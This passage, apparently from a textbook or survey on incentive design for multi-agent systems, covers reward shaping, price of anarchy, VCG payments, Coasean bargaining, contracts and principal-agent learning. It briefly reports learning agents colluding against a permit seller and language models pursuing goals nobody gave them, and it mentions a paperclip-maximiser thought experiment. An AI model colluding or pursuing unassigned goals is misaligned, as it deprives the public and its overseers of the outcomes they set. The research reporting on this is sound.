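The slope of this function with respect to x_i is 12 − t − 2x_i, the same as the slope of agent i's own earnings. Φ peaks at 3 jobs each, where G is only 27. A flat charge of 4 changes the 12 in the formula to 8, which moves the peak to 2 jobs each. With a shared or difference reward, any change that raises an agent's reward also raises G, but the agents can still stop at a minor peak, as the two agents that both use format B do.

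### Moving in turn or all at once

The argument about climbing assumes that the agents move one at a time. Suppose instead that the three agents on the server start with 3 jobs each, and in every round all switch at once to whatever would have been best against the others' last choices.

| Round | Jobs per agent, shared or difference reward | G | Jobs per agent, flat charge of 4 | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
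| Start | 3 | 27 | 3 | 27 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 27 |
| 2 | 6 | −108 | 3 | 27 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 27 |

With a shared or difference reward, an agent's best choice is 6 minus the number of jobs the others submitted. Each agent sees 6 jobs from the others and withdraws all its own, which leaves the server empty. Each then sees an empty server and submits 6 jobs. The total of 18 is far past the point where every job is a net loss. Any one of these moves would have raised G if the other agents had kept their job counts the same. Under the flat charge, the agents alternate between 3 jobs and 1, and G never rises above the 27 they produced without a charge.

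If the agents take turns instead, both designs work. With a shared or difference reward, the group stops after one move at the efficient but unequal division shown earlier, with 0, 3 and 3 jobs. Under the flat charge, the agents move to 1, 2 and 2.5 jobs in the first round and to 1.75, 1.88 and 2.19 in the second. By then G is 35.96, and the agents keep approaching 2 jobs each.

Smaller steps also stop the swings. Suppose all three agents still move at once, but each goes only halfway to its best choice. Under the flat charge, each agent's best choice is 1 job, so it moves from 3 jobs to 2 and stays there. With a shared or difference reward, each moves from 3 to 1.5, then to 2.25, then to 1.875, getting closer to 2 each time. The division ends up equal this time because all three always make the same correction.

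If each agent moves a fraction s of the way to its best choice in each round, its distance from 2 jobs is multiplied by 1 − 3s with a shared or difference reward and by 1 − 2s under the flat charge. With a full step (s = 1), a shared or difference reward multiplies the distance by −2, so the swings grow until the agents reach zero jobs and can't go lower. The flat charge multiplies it by −1, so the swings stay the same size. The agents settle on 2 jobs if s is below 2/3 with a shared or difference reward, or below 1 under the flat charge.

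### How large a step is safe

Grassi (2026), in *Mechanism-Based Intelligence*, gives a general form of this condition. A planner knows how the agents' actions affect a loss for the whole system and tells each agent the slope of that loss with respect to its own action. The agent subtracts its own marginal cost, which the planner doesn't need to know, and moves in the direction that reduces the total loss. The size of its move is the slope times a step size η. The planner charges each agent for its full effect on the system, so this is a potential game. Grassi proves that simultaneous steps converge to the best outcome if

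η < 2/L,

where L is the loss's maximum curvature, a bound on how fast its slopes change as the agents move.

One of Grassi's example losses is (X − Y)², where Y is a target for the agents' total output, plus a private cost for each agent. The server has the same form, since G = 36 − (X − 6)². With N agents, the curvature of (X − 6)² is 2N, because the agents' corrections add up. For three agents, L is 6, so η must be below 1/3. A step of size η takes an agent 2η of the way to its best choice, so this is the limit of 2/3 found above. With ten agents, each must move less than a fifth of the way. For the flat charge, the relevant curvature is that of Φ, which is 4 for three agents, so the limit is a full step, and agents that take full steps cycle forever.

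Grassi's theorem assumes that there is only one best outcome. The server case has many, because any division of 6 jobs among the agents is equally good, but the total still settles at 6 if η stays within the same limit.

In Grassi's simulations, steps below the limit always converged and steps above it diverged. The computation for one round grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents, up to 10 million. For losses like the server's, the number of rounds also grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents, because the permitted step shrinks as agents are added. The planner also needs an upper bound on the curvature of the agents' private costs to choose a safe step. If thinking takes effort, agents stop near the best outcome instead of reaching it, since a small further gain isn't worth the effort.

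These guarantees depend on the loss having a single valley. In a test with several valleys, the agents stopped at a loss 62% above the lowest possible, although this was 45% better than the result with free-riding. Agents that learn by policy gradients usually take small steps, so they are more likely to get stuck in this way than to swing back and forth. Swinging is a greater risk for agents that observe the current load and immediately make what looks like the best response.

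### The worst and the best equilibrium

The price of anarchy is the value of the worst equilibrium divided by the value of the best attainable outcome, which was 0.6 for the two data formats. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. It is 1 for the formats because their best equilibrium is also the best attainable outcome.

Researchers have worked out both numbers for coverage problems, in which agents choose sites to cover and each site counts once no matter how many agents cover it. Suppose sites P and Q are each worth 1. Agent 1 can cover P or Q, and agent 2 can cover P or nothing. The highest possible total is 2, reached when agent 1 covers Q and agent 2 covers P.

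If the agents receive difference rewards, which this literature calls marginal contributions, the group can stay at half the optimum. When agent 1 is at P and agent 2 does nothing, neither has a reason to move. Agent 1 contributes 1 at P and would contribute the same at Q, and agent 2 would add nothing by joining agent 1 at P.

Under equal sharing, the agents at a site divide its value equally, which in coverage problems gives each agent its Shapley value. Agent 2 now gains 1/2 by joining agent 1 at P. This adds nothing to G, but it cuts agent 1's reward to 1/2 and gives agent 1 a reason to move to Q, so the best plan is the only equilibrium.

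A different example reverses the result. Suppose agent 1 can cover only P, which is worth 1, and agent 2 can cover P or a site Q worth 0.4. Under equal sharing, agent 2 earns 0.5 at P and 0.4 at Q, so both agents cover P and G is 1 instead of 1.4. With a difference reward, agent 2 earns nothing at P and moves to Q.

With difference rewards, the loss in a coverage problem is at most half the optimum. If an equilibrium leaves a site uncovered that the best plan covers, the agent that covers it in the best plan could move there and contribute the site's full value. Since the agent gains nothing by moving, its current contribution must be at least as large. The agents' contributions total at most G, the value of the equilibrium, so the missing sites are worth at most G and the best plan at most 2G. The same bound holds for a shared reward, because it has the same equilibria.

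### Trading the worst case against the best

A designer can do better in the worst case by giving up the guarantee that the best outcome is an equilibrium. Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, studied rules under which an agent's reward depends only on the value of its site and the number of agents there. Suppose at most two agents can ever cover the same site, and each receives a fraction c of its value when both do. With a difference reward c is 0, and under equal sharing it is 1/2. Their formulas give these guarantees:

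| Fraction c for each of two agents | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1/4 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A larger c makes joining an occupied site more attractive, which can lead the first agent to an uncovered one, as in the example with two sites worth 1. But it also gives agents a reason to stay on an occupied site worth 1 when they could cover another worth slightly less than c. The group then gets 1 instead of almost 1 + c, which gives the price of stability in the table.

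If any number of agents can cover a site, the prices of anarchy and stability under equal sharing both fall towards 1/2. The difference reward has the same worst case and keeps the best outcome as an equilibrium, so equal sharing no longer has an advantage over it. The rule with the best worst case, which Martin Gairing found in 2009, gives agents who cover the same site less than an equal share. When up to ten agents can cover a site, it gives each of two agents 42% of the site's value, each of three 25% and each of four 18%. In large groups, its price of anarchy approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63.

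That is also the best guarantee possible for any fast centralised method on the standard version of the problem, unless P equals NP. But Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that every rule of this kind with a price of anarchy of 1 − 1/e has a price of stability no higher than 1 − 1/e. The trade-off begins once the price of anarchy rises above 1/2. At 0.55, the price of stability can be at most 0.85, and at 0.6, at most 0.75.

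Factored rewards never mislead an agent about its effect on G, yet a rule that sometimes does can produce a better outcome in its worst equilibrium. The better choice depends on how the agents learn. Some learning rules can steer a group to the best equilibrium, for instance by having agents move one at a time and occasionally choose an action that looks slightly worse. With such a rule, the price of stability matters most, and a shared or difference reward is the natural choice. If the designer can't influence which equilibrium the agents reach, Gairing's rule offers more protection against a bad one.

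The trade-off disappears when agents have more information. Ramaswamy and colleagues let each agent find the best site it could cover, excluding those that others already cover, and compare it with the best uncovered site available to a wider set of agents. This set includes any agent on a site that the first agent could use, any agent on a site that one of those agents could use, and so on. The agent receives its difference reward if its own option is at least as good, and its reward under Gairing's rule otherwise.

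Suppose again that agent 1 is at P while agent 2, which can cover only P, does nothing. Agent 2 learns that agent 1 is blocking its site and that agent 1 could cover an uncovered site worth 1. Agent 2 therefore switches to Gairing's rule, which rewards it with half the value of P for joining agent 1 there, and agent 1 then moves to Q. In the other example, agent 2 could cover the uncovered site itself, so it receives its difference reward and moves there. This combined rule does as well as Gairing's in the worst case, and the best outcome is always an equilibrium. Giving every agent the full G as its reward doesn't achieve both, even though G contains information about the whole system.

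### Beyond coverage

*Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden, 2018) extends this approach to problems where a resource's value can depend in any way on how many agents use it. The paper calculates a rule's exact price of anarchy with a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. A second linear program finds the rule with the best worst case. The designer needs to know how value depends on the number of agents, but not which resources there will be or which agents can use them.

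In the second part of that work, Paccagnan and Marden (2018) tested the rules on a problem in which vehicles choose targets of different value and each vehicle succeeds with probability 0.8. A second vehicle adds some value at a target, but less than the first. They generated 100,000 random problems with 10 vehicles and 11 targets and searched each for its worst equilibrium.

| Rule | Price of anarchy in theory | Worst result in the simulations |
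|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 0.556 | 0.715 |
| Equal sharing | 0.568 | 0.744 |
| Optimised rule | 0.688 | 0.802 |

The optimised rule still performed best on the random problems, although they were all milder than the theoretical worst case. The theory covers even problems built to defeat the rule, and a typical system may lose much less.

In a second test, a hundred storage nodes each chose up to five of 1,000 data items to keep for nearby users, taking turns to switch to their best choice. Over 100,000 simulated networks, they reached an equilibrium in between five and six rounds on average and never needed more than 11, even though finding an equilibrium can be very hard in general. The problem is at least as hard as any other in a broad class of searches for local optima. The nodes served more requests under the optimised rule than under equal sharing, both on average and in the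 worst case.

The guarantees are much weaker when agents become more valuable by working together. Suppose a common task yields j² when j agents work on it, and each of 20 agents also has a private task worth 1. If nobody is working on the common task, an agent that joined it alone would still earn only 1. All 20 agents can therefore stay on their private tasks and produce 20, instead of the 400 they could produce together. Paccagnan and Marden prove that equal sharing has the best possible price of anarchy for such problems, but with 20 agents and this value function it is only 1/20. For the difference reward, their formula gives 1/39. As in the choice between two data formats, a good outcome requires several agents to change at once.

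*Optimal Price of Anarchy in Cost-Sharing Games* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2019) studies the opposite problem, in which agents impose growing costs on one another. In one example, 20 agents choose among resources, and a resource used by j agents costs j^1.8 in total. The worst equilibrium can cost 1.17 times as much under Shapley sharing as under the best rule, and 1.45 times as much with difference rewards.

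On the server, by contrast, difference rewards always lead to the full 36, while Shapley sharing leads to 27. The server has only one queue, so any agent's job can replace any other's. When there are many resources and each agent can use only some of them, agents can get stuck in a wrong combination that no agent can fix by moving alone. Difference rewards therefore work better in the server example than they would in many larger systems.

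### Groups that move together

Agents with a shared reward can escape some bad equilibria if they can talk and change their actions jointly. The two agents on format B would both gain by switching to A together. In the coverage example, agent 1 could move to Q while agent 2 moves to P.

*Collaborative Coalitions in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2023) defines a k-strong equilibrium as an outcome where no group of up to k agents can raise G by changing its actions together. When k is 1, this is a Nash equilibrium. With a shared reward, a k-strong equilibrium always exists, because no group can improve on the outcome with the highest G. Groups that take turns choosing their best joint action will reach a k-strong equilibrium, since every change raises G.

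The strong price of anarchy compares the worst k-strong equilibrium with the optimum. In coverage problems, it rises from 1/2 when agents move alone to 1 when all of them can move together. Ferguson and colleagues use a linear program to calculate the values in between. They also show that a reward other than G might raise the guarantee further when groups are small.

Coordinating larger groups takes more work. Among 20 agents there are 210 groups of one or two, 1,350 groups of up to three, and over a million groups of any size, and each group has many joint actions to compare. The guarantee also depends on all the agents wanting to raise G. Two agents with difference rewards can sometimes both gain from a joint move that lowers G.

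### Agents that can't see one another

So far, each agent has known how many others use the resources it could choose. Singh, Wesley and Brown (2025), in *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks*, studied groups in which some agents are blind, meaning they can't observe anyone else's actions. In a coverage problem with difference rewards and κ blind agents among n, the price of anarchy is the larger of 1/(1 + κ) and 1/n. If all 15 agents are blind, they may all choose the same site and leave 14 other sites of almost equal value uncovered, which gives the group about 1/15 of the optimum.

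Singh and colleagues calculated the best possible rule for 15 agents and found that it did no better than the difference reward once even one agent was blind. A single blind agent reduces the best guarantee from about 0.63 to 0.5, which removes the advantage of Gairing's rule. In another test, the value of a resource grew with the square root of the number of agents using it. A rule optimised for full information remained close to the best possible after some agents lost contact, so a designer who can't predict failures may not need a separate rule for each one. But with some patterns of who can see whom, there may be no equilibrium, and the guarantee is then meaningless.

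A later study, *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (2026), proves that the difference reward gives the best price of anarchy in coverage problems for many information networks. When agents gain value by working together, the best design needs no communication between them, whatever the network. Paccagnan and Marden's result helps explain this. For such problems, one of the rules with the best worst case gives an agent the same reward for a resource however many others use it, so the agent can respond without observing the others.

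### When Shapley payments leave no equilibrium

Shapley sharing leads to an equilibrium in all the problems above if the agents can see one another. Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026) found in *Compensation Design* that this can fail when the payments come from a fixed budget. In their model, each agent decides whether to contribute to a platform, and contributing has a cost that the platform doesn't know. The value of the contributions never falls when another agent joins, but each agent adds less when more of the others take part. The platform divides its budget in proportion to the agents' Shapley values.

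Anagnostides and colleagues construct a family of cases with four agents and no equilibrium. In one, the budget is 100 and the agents' costs are 25, 16.7, 20 and 33.3. The agents cycle through the same choices without ever settling.

| Agents taking part | Next move | Mover's payment if it takes part | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | Agent 2 joins | 17.3 | 16.7 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Agent 1 leaves | 24.4 | 25 |
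| 2 and 3 | Agent 4 joins | 34.2 | 33.3 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | Agent 2 leaves | 15.8 | 16.7 |
| 3 and 4 | Agent 1 joins | 25.6 | 25 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | Agent 4 leaves | 32.7 | 33.3 |

After the last move, agents 1 and 3 remain and the cycle repeats. Each time an agent joins, the budget is divided differently and another agent's payment falls below its cost. No other combination is stable either. Such cases can occur even when every cost is tiny compared with the budget.

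The problem disappears if the platform pays by marginal contribution instead. If S is the set of agents taking part and v(S) is the value they produce, agent i receives

B · [v(S) − v(S without i)] / v(S),

where B is the budget. If c_i is the agent's cost, it gains by joining the set S exactly when

(1 − c_i/B) · v(S with i) > v(S).

Now let Φ(S) be v(S) multiplied by (1 − c_j/B) for every agent j in S. Under the condition, an agent gains by joining exactly when joining raises Φ, and the same holds for leaving. Φ is a weaker kind of potential than before, because it rises when an agent's reward rises but not necessarily by the same amount. This still guarantees that the agents stop if they move one at a time and every cost is below the budget.

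In the example with four agents, the platform can settle into an equilibrium in which only agents 1 and 3 join, producing a value of 68. If agent 2 also joined, the value would rise to 78, the same as with all four agents, but agent 2 would receive only 12.8, less than its cost of 16.7. The budget could cover the costs of all four agents, so the equilibrium yields 87% of the best affordable value.

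If no cost exceeds a fraction λ of the budget, every equilibrium yields at least (1 − λ)/(2 − λ) of the best affordable value. This is 47% when λ is 0.1, and it approaches half as λ shrinks. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that no deterministic rule that ignores the costs can guarantee more than half.

Finding one of these equilibria can still be very hard, and the agents can keep making improving moves for an extremely long time. Many learning methods do reach a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker kind of stability in which no agent would have done better on average by always taking the same action. When costs are small, its average value is also at least about half the best affordable value, under both Shapley payments and payments by marginal contribution. With Shapley payments, agents may therefore come and go indefinitely while the platform still receives a reasonable average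 value.

This could matter for Parallel, a startup building a search engine for AI agents, which estimates Shapley values to decide how much to pay publishers whose work the agents use. If the payments come from a fixed budget, publishers could have reason to keep joining and leaving even when their costs and the value of their work stay the same.

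## Agents with different owners

When several companies' agents share a server, nobody can make all of them pursue the joint utility. Each company wants its own jobs done and will replace an agent that gives up capacity to help a competitor. *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives* (Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about self-driving cars. In one road network, drivers who each minimise their own travel time take 65 minutes on average, and 80 minutes once a new road opens. Giving every car the same city-wide objective would help in theory, but passengers want their own trips to be short, even if the average gets worse.

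*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) describes buildings where agents from different suppliers will act for owners, tenants, operators and regulators. Agents come and go, and no designer can assume that they share a utility function. A designer can still set the payments, contracts and rules that govern how the agents deal with one another. To set these well, the designer usually needs to know what each outcome is worth to each agent's owner, but the owners have reasons to misreport it.

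### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism

Suppose the server's operator offers one hour of exclusive use, worth 10 to company A, 7 to B and 4 to C. Only the companies know these values. The operator asks for sealed bids, gives the hour to the highest bidder and charges it the second-highest bid. If all three bid honestly, A wins, pays 7 and gains 3.

No company can gain by lying about what the hour is worth to it. A's bid determines whether A wins but not the price, which is B's bid of 7. Bidding 8 instead of 10 would therefore save A nothing, and bidding below 7 would lose it the hour. If B bid 11 to beat A, it would pay 10 for an hour worth 7 to it. The 7 that A pays also equals the harm A does to the others by taking part, since B would otherwise have won the hour.

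The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends this to any decision that affects several parties. Each owner i reports a valuation v_i, which gives the value to it of every possible outcome. The operator picks the outcome a* with the highest total reported value. Owner i then pays

p_i = max over b of Σ_{j≠i} v_j(b) − Σ_{j≠i} v_j(a*),

where b runs over the possible outcomes and both sums leave out owner i. The first term is the most that the others could have had without i, and the second is what they get with i present. This is the Clarke payment.

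An owner that reports truthfully ends up with v_i(a*) − p_i, which is

Σ_j v_j(a*) − max over b of Σ_{j≠i} v_j(b).

The first term is now the total value to everyone, and the owner's report can't change the second term. If the owner lies, the operator maximises a false total, so the true total can only stay the same or fall. Telling the truth is therefore the owner's best choice whatever the others report, which makes the mechanism incentive compatible.

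On the server, suppose each job is worth 12 − X to company A as before, but 10 − X to B and 8 − X to C, where X is still the total number of jobs. The best plan gives all the capacity to A, which submits 6 jobs worth 6 each. Without A, the others could earn at most 25, with B submitting 5 jobs worth 5 each. With A they earn nothing, so A pays 25 and keeps 11 of its 36. B and C pay nothing, because their presence doesn't change what anyone else earns.

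| Report | Jobs that company runs | Their true value | Payment | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reports 12 (true) | 6 | 36 | 25 | 11 |
| A reports 14 | 7 | 35 | 25 | 10 |
| A reports 11 | 5.5 | 35.75 | 25 | 10.75 |
| A reports 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B reports 14 instead of 10 | 7 | 21 | 36 | −15 |

Both a difference reward and the amount an owner keeps under the Clarke rule equal the joint utility minus a term outside the agent's control. A difference reward calculates that term by holding the other agents' actions fixed, whereas the Clarke rule assumes they would have adjusted optimally to the owner's absence. With three identical companies at 2 jobs each, each agent's difference reward was 4. Under the Clarke rule, if one company were absent, the other two would have expanded to 6 jobs between them and earned the full 36, so each company pays its entire 12 and keeps nothing.

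The Clarke payment is one of a family of payment rules. Ng and colleagues explain that truth-telling remains best if the operator replaces the first term with any amount that depends only on the others' reports. If that amount is zero, the operator pays every owner the value that the others get, which is a shared reward in real money. In the example with A, B and C, the operator would have to pay B and C 36 each. Under the Clarke version, the operator never pays anything out. A truthful participant is also never worse off than if it had not taken part, as long as no outcome is worth less than zero to anybody.

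### Decisions that follow one another

Agents on a server make many decisions, and each one affects what they can do later. Ng and colleagues therefore run the mechanism at every step. Each agent submits its valuation of every joint action, including the future rewards it expects minus the future payments it expects to make. The mechanism then picks the joint action and collects the Clarke payments. Truthful reporting is best for an agent if the others also report truthfully, which is a weaker guarantee than the one for a single decision.

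The agents also have to agree on what a valuation includes. In an example by Ng and colleagues, two agents stand at the entrance to a tunnel that fits only one of them, with a treasure at the end worth 100 to the first and 90 to the second. If both report these values, the first agent enters, pays 90 and gains 10. But if the first anticipates the payment and reports only the 10 it expects to keep, while the second still reports 90, the second agent enters and 10 of value is lost. If both anticipate the payment, the first agent enters and pays nothing. Ng and colleagues also cite earlier work that found truthfulness harder to achieve when agents must learn their valuations from experience.

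### Comparable values and exact answers

The mechanism adds up valuations, so they must be in the same unit. Money provides one, but a bid also reflects how much its owner can afford, and a rich company may bid more for a small convenience than a poor one can for an urgent need. A designer who cares about the distribution can't simply make the mechanism maximise equality instead of the total. According to Kwon and colleagues, a theorem Roberts proved in 1979 shows that incentive-compatible mechanisms can reliably optimise only a weighted sum of the participants' own objectives.

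Because VCG adds up everyone's welfare, it could protect people from a very capable agent only to a limited extent. Ng and colleagues consider a thought experiment in which an AI converts all available resources into paperclips. As the damage grows, others eventually value stopping production more than the AI values making more paperclips, and the mechanism stops it. They note that the mechanism fails if one agent's welfare outweighs everyone else's combined.

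VCG also requires the operator to find the exact best outcome, which can take too much computing when there are many combinations. Choosing which of eight agents to run on a task already means comparing 256 groups. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (Eslami, 2026) simulates a shortcut that repeatedly adds the agent with the largest net benefit. The shortcut achieved 99.5% of the best possible utility under favourable assumptions, but as little as 66% when those assumptions failed.

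Even a good shortcut can remove the incentive to be honest. Suppose the server has two free hours. Company A needs both and values them at 10, while B and C need one each and value it at 8. The best plan serves B and C for a total of 16, but an operator that uses the shortcut of accepting the highest bid first gives both hours to A. If B claims that its hour is worth 11, the operator accepts B first, and then C, because A no longer fits. If the Clarke formula uses the shortcut's results instead of the exact maximum, B pays 10 − 8 = 2 for an hour it values at 8, so it gains 6 by lying. Here the lie leads to the best plan, but when companies can gain by lying, the operator can no longer trust the bids it uses to make decisions.

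### Payments that don't balance

In the examples so far, the operator ends up with payments of 7 for the exclusive hour and 25 or 36 for the jobs. Returning this money to the companies is not straightforward. For example, a refund that grows with the price would give them a reason to push the price up. Holmström's proof for teams depended on a similar conflict between good incentives and a balanced budget.

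Trade between two parties has the opposite problem. Suppose company A has already reserved an hour that is worth 6 to it and 10 to company B, so a sale would create a gain of 4. Ng and colleagues show that if the Clarke payment is applied directly, the seller loses money whether or not it sells, and has to pay to keep its own property if no sale takes place. They correct this by requiring that nobody pays anything without a trade. When a trade does happen, B pays 6, the value that A reported, and A receives 10, the value that B reported. Each side reports honestly because its own report doesn't set its price, but somebody else has to supply the difference of 4.

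Two companies could instead agree on a fixed price of 8. The budget then balances and neither has a reason to lie, but if the hour is worth 6 to A and 7 to B, B won't buy it, even though both would gain from a trade at a price between 6 and 7. They could negotiate such a price, but A gains by claiming a higher value and B by claiming a lower one.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no cleverer rule avoids this choice. When a buyer and a seller each know only their own value, and either value might turn out to be the higher one, no mechanism can do all of the following:

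- make honesty each side's best choice, given what it believes about the other
- bring about every worthwhile trade and no others
- leave neither side worse off than without the mechanism
- balance its budget

Ghoroghi applies the theorem to the renovation of rented buildings, where the landlord pays for insulation and the tenant gets the lower heating bills. Since no mechanism can guarantee a bargain that is efficient, voluntary and self-financing, he asks which property to give up, and treats public subsidy as part of the mechanism. He notes that the two sides may disagree about the probabilities of different energy prices over the next 25 years, and a rule that makes honesty the best strategy under one set of beliefs may fail under another. VCG doesn't depend on beliefs, but in a two-party trade it runs the deficit just described.

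Balance, the requirement that every loss fall on somebody, also limits what agents can achieve by taking on part of one another's losses. Kwon and colleagues analysed a game in which two players each choose an effort between 0 and 1, and their combined result is best when both choose one half. Under balance, sharing losses can lead the players to efforts that are both below one half or both above it, but never to one above and one below. If the players may discard part of a loss, sharing can lead them to any combination of efforts.

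### Taxes, permits and bargains

An authority can set a Pigouvian charge without reports from the owners, but it must estimate the harm itself. Ronald Coase's 1960 article *The Problem of Social Cost* suggested that the parties could often settle a dispute over harm by bargaining, if it is clear who owns the right in question.

Suppose three identical companies each have 2 jobs on the server, and one of them, A, wants to add a third job that would bring it 3 and harm the others by a total of 4. If A has the right to add the job, the others can pay it 3.5 to hold back, which leaves everyone better off than if the job were added. If the others have the right to refuse, A would have to pay them at least 4 for something worth 3 to it, so it won't. The job stays off the server in both cases, and the right only affects who would have to pay. This is an example of the Coase theorem, which assumes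 that bargaining costs nothing.

In practice, bargaining has costs, which grow with the number of parties. Private information adds to them, because A can claim the extra job is worth 3.9, and if it insists on more than 4, the deal fails. Tradable permits reduce the need for bargaining, because the companies that benefit most from causing the harm can buy permits from the others or at auction.

Ng and colleagues compare a tax with permits for two oil refineries that earn 20 cents on each litre of fuel. One refinery emits twice as much greenhouse gas per litre as the other. The authority estimates the harm at $190 per ton and can either tax emissions at that rate or auction 15,000 one-ton permits a day.

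| Rule | Fuel per day (million litres) | Emissions per day (tons) | Value of fuel minus harm ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No price on pollution | 200 | 302,664 | −17.5 |
| Tax of $190 per ton | 113 | 28,040 | 17.4 |
| 15,000 permits | 97 | 15,000 | 16.6 |

Ng and colleagues report 28,682 tons for the tax, but their formulas give 28,040. If $190 is the true harm, the cap is too strict and wastes about $0.7 million a day compared with the tax. If the authority has underestimated the harm, the cap may be the better choice. A tax fixes the price of pollution and lets the quantity vary, while permits do the reverse, so the choice depends on whether the authority knows the right price or the right quantity better.

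The authority sold the permits in five lots of 3,000, each in a second-price auction. When the refineries bid what each lot was worth to them at the time, the cleaner one won three lots and made $3.1 million. The dirtier one won two and made $5.3 million, because it bought later, when its competitor needed permits less. The authority collected $11.2 million.

Ng and colleagues then replaced these bidders with two learning agents. When each agent was rewarded for its own refinery's profit, they learned to let the average price fall to about $100 per permit, and each made around $9 million. When both were rewarded for their joint profit, the price fell to zero and they kept all $19.49 million. They had learned to collude against the seller without exchanging a message. When each was also rewarded for the other's losses, the price stayed near $550.

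The refineries' profits and the authority's revenue add up to roughly $19.5 million with either of the first two rewards, and also with the simple bidders. The agents' rewards changed who kept the money but hardly changed how much fuel the refineries produced, and emissions could not exceed the cap. A shared reward for agents whose owners are supposed to compete can therefore deprive the public of revenue even though the cap still limits pollution.

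### Contracts between agents

Agents can also agree to transfer reward among themselves. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), one agent proposes a contract that moves reward between agents depending on what they do. Any agent can veto it. If all accept, they remain free to act as they like, but the transfers happen automatically.

One example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each get −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Defecting is better for each player whatever the other does. If a contract requires a defector to pay the other player 1.5, a player that defects alone gets −1.5 instead of 0, and one that cooperates alone gets −1.5 instead of −3. Cooperating is now always better. Both players accept the contract because it raises each one's result from −2 to −1.

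The three companies on the server could agree that each pays the others 4 for every job it submits beyond its second. When each submits 2 jobs, none gains by adding more, and each earns 12 instead of the 9 it would earn without a contract. The fee equals the flat Pigouvian charge, but in equilibrium no company pays it, and any payments stay among the companies.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that contracts lead to the best joint outcome in every game where all agents can observe everything, if the proposer can choose from a rich enough set of contracts. This holds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium in which no agent relies on a threat it wouldn't carry out. Roughly, the other agents accept any offer that leaves them no worse off than without a contract, and the proposer keeps the rest of the total reward, so it does best by making that total as large as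 possible.

The proposer also takes the entire gain. On the server, it would get 18, and the other two companies would each get 9, which is what they can earn without a contract. Christoffersen and colleagues found no easy remedy, since the best outcome is no longer guaranteed if two or more agents can make proposals. The theorem doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite, whose buyer and seller don't know each other's values. A proposer that has to guess what the others would accept will sometimes ask for too much.

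The experiments used five games with 2, 4 and 8 learning agents. In one, an ambulance stuck behind a line of cars loses 100 in reward for every step of delay, while each car loses 1. The ambulance can offer a contract that transfers reward to cars based on how far behind it they are when it reaches the merge. Agents with contracts generally did much better than agents that had no contracts or could only give each other gifts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, groups of all sizes reached the best outcome with contracts.

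Ordinary training failed in the harder games because the agents had to learn which contracts to propose before they knew how they would behave under them. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore spent 90% of the training on randomly drawn contracts and only the last 10% on proposing and accepting them. The agents then did as well as or better than a single controller of all agents in most of the complex games, although the controller did better in a simple public goods game. The researchers wrote the contract terms, such as a payment for each piece of waste removed from a river, and the agents chose only the amount, so using the method in a new environment requires someone to know in advance which behaviour the contract should reward.

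### Learning what to pay

More recent work starts from the principal-agent problem, in which one party, the principal, relies on another that knows more or acts unobserved. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that even a language model that delegates work to other models faces this problem. The supervising model doesn't see everything the others have read or how they reached their answers, and experiments have found models that pursue goals nobody gave them. A company that owns all its agents may therefore still face some of the problems of separate ownership.

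Hidden information, such as a seller's knowledge that a car is defective, differs from hidden action, such as how hard an employee works. Paying for results helps with hidden action. In one example, a gold mine yields $2,000 if a search succeeds and $500 otherwise, and hard work raises the chance of success from one third to two thirds. A worker on a fixed wage has no reason to work hard, so the mine expects $1,000. With a $100 bonus for success, working hard raises the worker's expected pay by about $33. If that is enough to cover the effort, the mine expects about $1,433 after paying the bonus.

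To set such a bonus, the principal must know what the effort costs the agent. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* gives a method for finding this out when the agent's actions harm the principal. The smallest payment that makes an agent choose action a in state s is

τ(s, a) = max over a′ of Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a),

where Q is the total reward the agent can expect after each action. The principal doesn't know Q, so it offers a payment for a while, observes how often the agent takes the action, and raises or lowers the offer until it has narrowed down the amount. It then learns which actions are worth paying for.

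Suppose two companies on the server submit 2 jobs each and want the third to submit 2 as well. The third would otherwise submit 4 and earn 16 instead of 12, so the smallest sufficient payment is 4. The two companies would gain 8 if the third submitted only 2, so the payment is worthwhile. For a single decision, the gain to the principal (here, the two companies) minus the payment equals total welfare minus a constant, so a principal that pursues its own profit chooses the best joint outcome. This is the logic of the VCG mechanism with the payment reversed, because the party that suffers the harm pays the party that causes it.

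The method has a proof that the average loss of welfare shrinks towards zero over many repetitions. The proof covers one principal and one agent, and assumes that the agent learns to respond well to the payments it is offered and that the principal can observe every state often enough. An agent that understood how the principal searches for the right payment could refuse good offers to get better ones. If several parties were harmed, each would prefer to let the others pay.

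### Mechanisms described in a prompt

Language models have their own tendencies to cooperate in such situations. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, released in 2025 or earlier, on 1,535 scenarios in which two sides each choose between two actions. In one scenario, a defence minister chooses between accepting limits on autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment, while a rival makes the same choice. Each model played both sides. On average, the models reached the outcome with the highest total welfare in 61% of scenarios.

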